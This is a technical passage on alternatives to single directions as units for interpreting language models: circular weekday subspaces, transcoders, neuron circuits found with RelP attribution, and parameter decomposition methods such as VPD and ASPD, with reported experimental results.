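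Neurons meet two criteria for canonical units. They are unique in a given model, and together they account for everything its MLPs write apart from a constant bias. But they fail a third, atomicity, because many of them respond to several unrelated things. An analyst who chooses neurons gets an indisputable list of units but has to do more work to interpret them.

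## Alternatives to single directions as the unit of analysis

Researchers can explain GPT-2 small using units other than neurons and single residual-stream directions. Some group several directions into one unit, some pair a direction that an MLP reads with one that it writes, and some decompose the weight matrices. Others argue that neurons still work well if researchers choose and measure them properly.

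| Unit | What one unit consists of | Does it need training? |
|---|---|---|
| Subspace | Two or more stream directions that belong together | Usually, because the search starts from an SAE |
| Transcoder latent | A direction read from an MLP's input and a direction added to its output | Yes |
| Neuron | Input weights, a bias, GELU and output weights | No |
| Weight component | A direction that one weight matrix reads and a direction that it writes | Yes |

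### Subspaces

The days of the week form a cycle, which is awkward to represent along one direction. Suppose a model instead places the seven days at equal distances around a circle of radius 1. These are the projections of each day onto Monday's direction:

| Day | Projection |
|---|---|
| Monday | 1 |
| Tuesday and Sunday | 0.62 |
| Wednesday and Saturday | −0.22 |
| Thursday and Friday | −0.90 |

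This projection doesn't distinguish Tuesday from Sunday, but two coordinates together identify every day. The circle also makes arithmetic simple, because moving two days ahead is a rotation by about 103 degrees from any starting day.

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found circles of this kind in layer 7 of GPT-2 small. The days of the week, the months, and the years of the 20th century each lie around a circle in order.

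Any two directions span a plane, so calling a feature two-dimensional requires a definition. Engels and colleagues call a feature *irreducible* if no rotation of its coordinates splits it into parts that are statistically independent or parts that never occur together. A location feature would be reducible if latitude and longitude varied independently, since it would be two one-dimensional features. A dog-breed feature would be reducible if each breed had its own direction and only one breed occurred at a time. The weekday circle is at least approximately irreducible, because knowing one coordinate narrows down the other and both are nonzero for most days.

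Engels and colleagues found the circles using Bloom's SAEs. An SAE could cover a plane with a few latents, but most days would then need several active at once. Training for sparsity favours many latents in the same plane, each covering a small part of the circle, so neighbouring latents have similar decoder directions. Engels and colleagues therefore grouped the decoder directions by cosine similarity into 1,000 clusters. For each cluster, they rebuilt the activations from its latents alone and plotted them along their principal components. The circles appeared in the second and third components. The first component reflected how strongly the cluster was active, so the full shape is closer to a cone.

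They also scored every cluster for how hard it was to split. The clusters for days, months and years, which they had already picked out by eye, ranked 9th, 28th and 15th. They found few other interpretable examples and could not tell whether such features are rare, have more than two dimensions, or were missed by the clustering.

GPT-2 small doesn't seem to use its circles for calendar arithmetic. It correctly answered 8 of 49 questions like "Two days from Monday is" and 10 of 144 similar questions about months, while guessing would get about 7 and 12. Engels and colleagues therefore ran their causal tests on Mistral 7B, which answered 31 weekday and 125 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B, which answered 29 and 143. They moved the activation at the word "Monday" to another day's point on the circle and set everything outside the plane to its average. In early layers, this changed the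 answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. When they tried other points in Mistral's plane, the answer depended on the angle. These results are good evidence that Mistral and Llama compute with the circle, but the evidence for GPT-2 small shows only that the circles exist.

A circle lies in a plane, which is a linear subspace with two ordinary directions as its axes. Engels and colleagues accept this and dispute only the claim that every feature has one dimension. An activation can still be a sum of features, and analysts can still use projections. But they should read a dictionary differently, because a latent for Monday and a latent for Tuesday may be two samples from one feature. Another training run could divide the same circle at different points, which would make dictionaries more unstable.

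Identifying the subspace that contains a shape is less informative when the shape bends through many dimensions. GPT-2's position vectors, for example, form a helix, according to earlier work cited by Engels and colleagues, and a helix needs at least three dimensions. If a curve wound through 20 dimensions, the subspace containing it would consist almost entirely of points that the model never uses, so identifying that subspace would be correct but would not describe the curve's shape. Researchers often call curved shapes like these *manifolds*, and later work on them includes *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (2025) and *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026).

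### Transcoders

A subspace, like a direction, describes what the stream contains at one place. To explain how an MLP turns one pattern into another, an analyst needs a unit with an input and an output. *Transcoders* provide one. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, trained them on GPT-2 small and two Pythia models. With x for the MLP's input, a transcoder computes

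z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

TC(x) = W_dec z + b_dec

This is nearly the same network as an SAE, and it trains with the same kind of L1 penalty. But an SAE learns to rebuild its own input, while a transcoder learns to predict what the MLP will add to the stream. Putting the transcoder in the MLP's place changes the second addition in a layer to

x(after the layer) ≈ x(after attention) + TC(x)

Each transcoder latent then describes a simple rule for the MLP, which adds some of the decoder direction to its output if its input contains enough of the encoder direction. An SAE latent also has two directions, but both concern the same activation, so it can only indicate that a pattern is present. An analyst who wanted to connect the latents of an SAE before the MLP to those of another after it would still have to work through the 3,072 neurons in between. A transcoder describes what these neurons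 compute together, but not what each one contributes.

Connections between transcoder latents in different layers have a simple form:

contribution to a later latent's input = earlier activation × (earlier decoder direction · later encoder direction)

The dot product comes from the weights, so it is the same for every text. If it is 0.4, the earlier latent adds 1.2 wherever its activation is 3 and nothing wherever it is off. OpenAI's formula for neurons has the same structure, but an analyst has far fewer active connections to follow with sparse latents.

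Dunefsky and colleagues tested how much they could learn from these connections by working out what latents respond to without looking at any text. Latent 355 in layer 8 was strongly active on one hidden token. They traced its inputs back to layer 0 and found latents for a semicolon at that token, a year such as 1973 one token earlier, a surname before that and an opening bracket further back. They identified these from the dot products between the encoder directions and the token vectors. They guessed that latent 355 fires on semicolons in citations, then looked at its top examples, which included "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)". This is a stricter test than writing an explanation after reading the examples, though it covers only a few latents.

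Dunefsky and colleagues compared transcoder latents directly with neurons on prompts such as "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", which GPT-2 small should continue with a number above 37. Earlier research had found that the MLP in layer 10 matters for this task. The researchers ran 100 versions of the prompt, one for each two-digit number, and ranked that layer's neurons and latents by how much their activations varied. They then set all but the top few to zero. With fewer than 24 units left, latents preserved the model's performance better than neurons did.

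The 24th latent made the results sharply worse because it raised the scores of all two-digit endings about equally. Without it, a handful of latents recovered most of the performance, while it took many more neurons to do as well. The main latents detected years in a certain range and promoted the years after that range. A single stream direction can't express this rule, because the pattern the latent reads differs from the one it writes.

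The comparison disadvantages neurons in two ways. A neuron can vary a lot between prompts without affecting the answer, so ranking neurons by variance may select the wrong ones. Setting the other neurons to zero also removes anything they contribute equally to every prompt. Latents go through the same procedure, but most are already zero. Removing the 24th latent after seeing the results also favoured the transcoder, though it never fully matched the original model.

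Transcoders seem to be about as good as SAEs by the usual measures. On GPT-2 small, they did at least as well as SAEs trained on the MLP's output at preserving the model's predictions for a given L0, though the learning rate was tuned only for the transcoders. In a blind test on Pythia-410M, raters judged 41 of 50 transcoder latents and 38 of 50 SAE latents interpretable, a difference too small to favour either.

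### Neurons with better attribution

A better way of choosing neurons can make them look much more efficient. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, compared neurons with SAE latents in Llama 3.1 8B on subject-verb agreement. After "The athlete that the managers like", for example, the model should prefer "does" to "do". For each of four sentence types, they used 300 sentence pairs to find a *circuit* (a set of units that accounts for the behaviour) and 40 other pairs to test it.

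The test sets every unit outside the circuit to its average activation. With D for the difference in logits between the right and wrong verb, it measures

faithfulness = (D with only the circuit − D with nothing) / (D of the full model − D with nothing)

where "nothing" means that every unit is at its average. If the full model has a D of 4, the circuit alone 3.6 and nothing 0, faithfulness is 0.9. A second measure, *completeness*, averages out the circuit itself and keeps the rest. Despite the name, the best value is 0, which means that the remaining units can't do the task.

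Earlier comparisons used the coordinates of the MLP's output as their neuron baseline. Those coordinates have no privileged basis, so they were a poor stand-in for neurons. One of the two changes Arora and colleagues made was to use the actual neuron activations instead, which made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

The other change was to the *attribution method*, which estimates every neuron's importance without ablating each one separately. The older method, integrated gradients, averages several estimates. Its replacement, *RelP*, scores each neuron as

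score = (activation on this sentence − activation on its partner) × gradient

where the partner has a subject of the other number, and the gradient is how fast D changes with the neuron's activation. RelP computes this gradient after fixing the attention weights, the normalisation's divisor and the activation function's multiplier at their values for the sentence. What remains is almost entirely addition and multiplication by constants, which makes the gradient less erratic. It needs one backward pass through the model, compared with ten for integrated gradients in this study.

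With RelP, circuits of about 200 neurons were nearly perfectly faithful and complete. Circuits built from SAE latents for the MLPs' outputs needed about as many units, so the SAEs' advantage in circuit size disappeared. RelP improved the SAE circuits only slightly. Tests on Gemma 2 2B and 9B support the result.

A circuit of this size can still be hard to understand. When Arora and colleagues traced a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, they found 257 important neurons. They sorted 23 that had meaningful descriptions into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing a group's activations changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. One neuron in layer 23 could switch the top answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 such questions. These effects are impressive for unmodified neurons, but the explanation left out the other 234.

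A small circuit also doesn't require monosemantic neurons. A neuron that responds to both plural nouns and chemical formulas could work perfectly in a circuit for verb agreement, because none of the test sentences would contain a formula. The result weakens the case for using SAE directions to explain a single behaviour. It is weaker evidence about whether one description can cover everything a neuron does.

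For the result to carry over to GPT-2 small, its simpler neurons would have to be selective enough. A neuron in Llama multiplies two readings of its input:

activation = SiLU(gate weights · x) × (input weights · x)

SiLU is similar to GELU, but a GPT-2 small neuron has only one set of input weights, so it lacks a second set that could switch it off in the wrong context. Arora and colleagues suggest that this kind of gating may let MLPs hold more features while staying sparse. If gating explains why Llama's circuits are small, GPT-2 small would need larger ones. GPT-2 small also has far fewer neurons than Llama, so each one may have to represent more features.

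RelP should be easy to adapt to GPT-2 small. GELU also multiplies its input by a factor, about 0.90 for an input of 1.27, and the method could hold that factor and LayerNorm's standard deviation fixed. A fair test would then use RelP to score neurons, SAE latents and transcoder latents from the same MLPs, keep the highest-scoring units of each kind, and set the rest to their averages. The existing evidence from GPT-2 small favors latents, since both the storytelling and the year experiments needed more neurons than latents, but neither experiment chose its neurons with RelP.

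### Parts of the weights

Another approach, *parameter decomposition*, looks for units in the weights. It writes a weight matrix as a sum of simple components:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Parameter decomposition splits a weight matrix into components that each read one direction, v, and write another, u, turning an input x into (v · x) u. With v = (0.6, 0.8) and u = (0, 2), an input of (5, 10) gives 11 × (0, 2) = (0, 22). An MLP's output matrix already divides into one such component per neuron, which reads the neuron's activation and writes along its output weights. The components found by parameter decomposition may instead combine many neurons, and there can be more of them than the matrix has rows or columns. The method also applies to attention, which has no neurons.

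*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) proposed finding the components that give the shortest description of what a network does on each input. Its method needed a lot of compute and was sensitive to its settings. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) introduced a more practical method in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, but demonstrated it only on slightly larger models.

Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, tried a version of that method on GPT-2 small with two sentences, "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf". They found 96 active components. Suppressing one tied to "Woods" in the first MLP made "golf" much less likely and left the model's recall of unrelated facts mostly unchanged. The model still answered "Tiger Woods" when asked for golf's most famous athlete, so the edit weakened the link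 from Woods to golf but not the reverse. Because the decomposition used only two sentences, it can't show what the components do on other text.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, decomposed a whole language model with a new version called VPD. The model has four layers and 67 million parameters, and its residual stream and MLPs have the same widths as GPT-2 small's. VPD split the model's 24 attention and MLP matrices into 38,912 components, of which about 10,000 were used. Processing a token required 205 of these components on average.

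In VPD, a component counts as unnecessary on a token only if removing it, wholly or partly, barely changes the output. This must hold for any combination of unnecessary components. Training approximates this requirement with random removals and with removals chosen to change the output as much as possible.

The weekday circle shows how this requirement is meant to prevent feature splitting. Suppose a matrix leaves vectors in the plane of the circle unchanged. Two perpendicular components can do this exactly. Seven components, one for each day, also give the right output if only the current day's component is on. The other six count as unnecessary only if switching them back on doesn't change the output, but with all seven on, the output for Monday is 3.5 times as long as it should be. VPD would therefore reject the seven components, although training an ordinary SAE favors something like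 them.

When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available VPD components eightfold, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, as intended. In transcoders trained on the same model, the number of latents in use grew roughly in line with the size of the dictionary. A language model that had to pick the odd text out of five did about as well with VPD components as with ordinary transcoder latents, once the researchers ignored components of very low importance.

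VPD's reconstruction is less convincing. Keeping only the components with any importance on each token raised the model's loss from 2.71 to 2.94, the level it had reached after 12% of its training. The protection against harmful removals is also limited. After 20 steps of searching for the most damaging combination of removals, the KL divergence from the original output was 0.83, but after 160 steps it was 25. A divergence of 25 means that removing supposedly unnecessary components can destroy the prediction, although Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness might not be desirable. They also saw signs that some components had two unrelated functions, depending on whether the projection onto v was positive or negative.

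GPT-2 small has since had a full decomposition of its own. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, split all 72 of its attention and MLP matrices into 442,368 components. Their method, ASPD, ties each component to a latent that also has to help rebuild the residual stream, as in an SAE. When the latent is active, the component is on:

output of the matrix ≈ sum of (v · x) u over the active components

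This makes it possible to interpret each component in the residual stream as well as locate it in the weights. In the layer 7 MLP, for example, a component that responds to NBC, ABC and Fox connects strongly to one that writes more general news-related information to the stream.

In the Mary-and-John task, Cao and colleagues found components for steps that Wang and colleagues had assigned to whole attention heads. One of these heads, in layer 8, helps stop the model from choosing the repeated name. Removing one pair of components from its weights greatly weakened the attention pattern that does this. The edit shows that the pair drives the pattern, but not how much the final answer depends on it. Some components were also less specific than the task requires. For example, one responded to tokens after any name, but the explanation called for one that responded only to tokens after "John".

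The largest model in these experiments is Qwen-3-8B, with about 8 billion parameters, but there Cao and colleagues decomposed only one attention matrix. They compared ASPD with VPD and a transcoder-based method on one matrix in each of three models, using a similar test with five texts. Guessing would score 0.20:

| Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASPD | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
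| Transcoder-based | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| VPD | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 |

The GPT-2 small matrix came from the first MLP, where many units just detect a single token, so the score there may be unusually high. VPD's low scores come from its competitors' experiments, and its own developers got better results on a small model decomposed as a whole. Still, the results for the larger models suggest that VPD has trouble learning about a matrix in the middle of a deep network from changes in the final output. ASPD instead learns from the output of the matrix itself.

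ASPD achieves this by dropping two of VPD's requirements that helped set parameter decomposition apart. The components no longer have to add up to the original matrix, and unnecessary ones no longer have to be removable in any combination. Cao and colleagues left these requirements out because they had mixed or harmful effects in their tests. Without them, ASPD can use seven components for the seven weekdays. Its components also depend on a learned dictionary of stream features, so a second training run might well divide GPT-2 small's weights differently.
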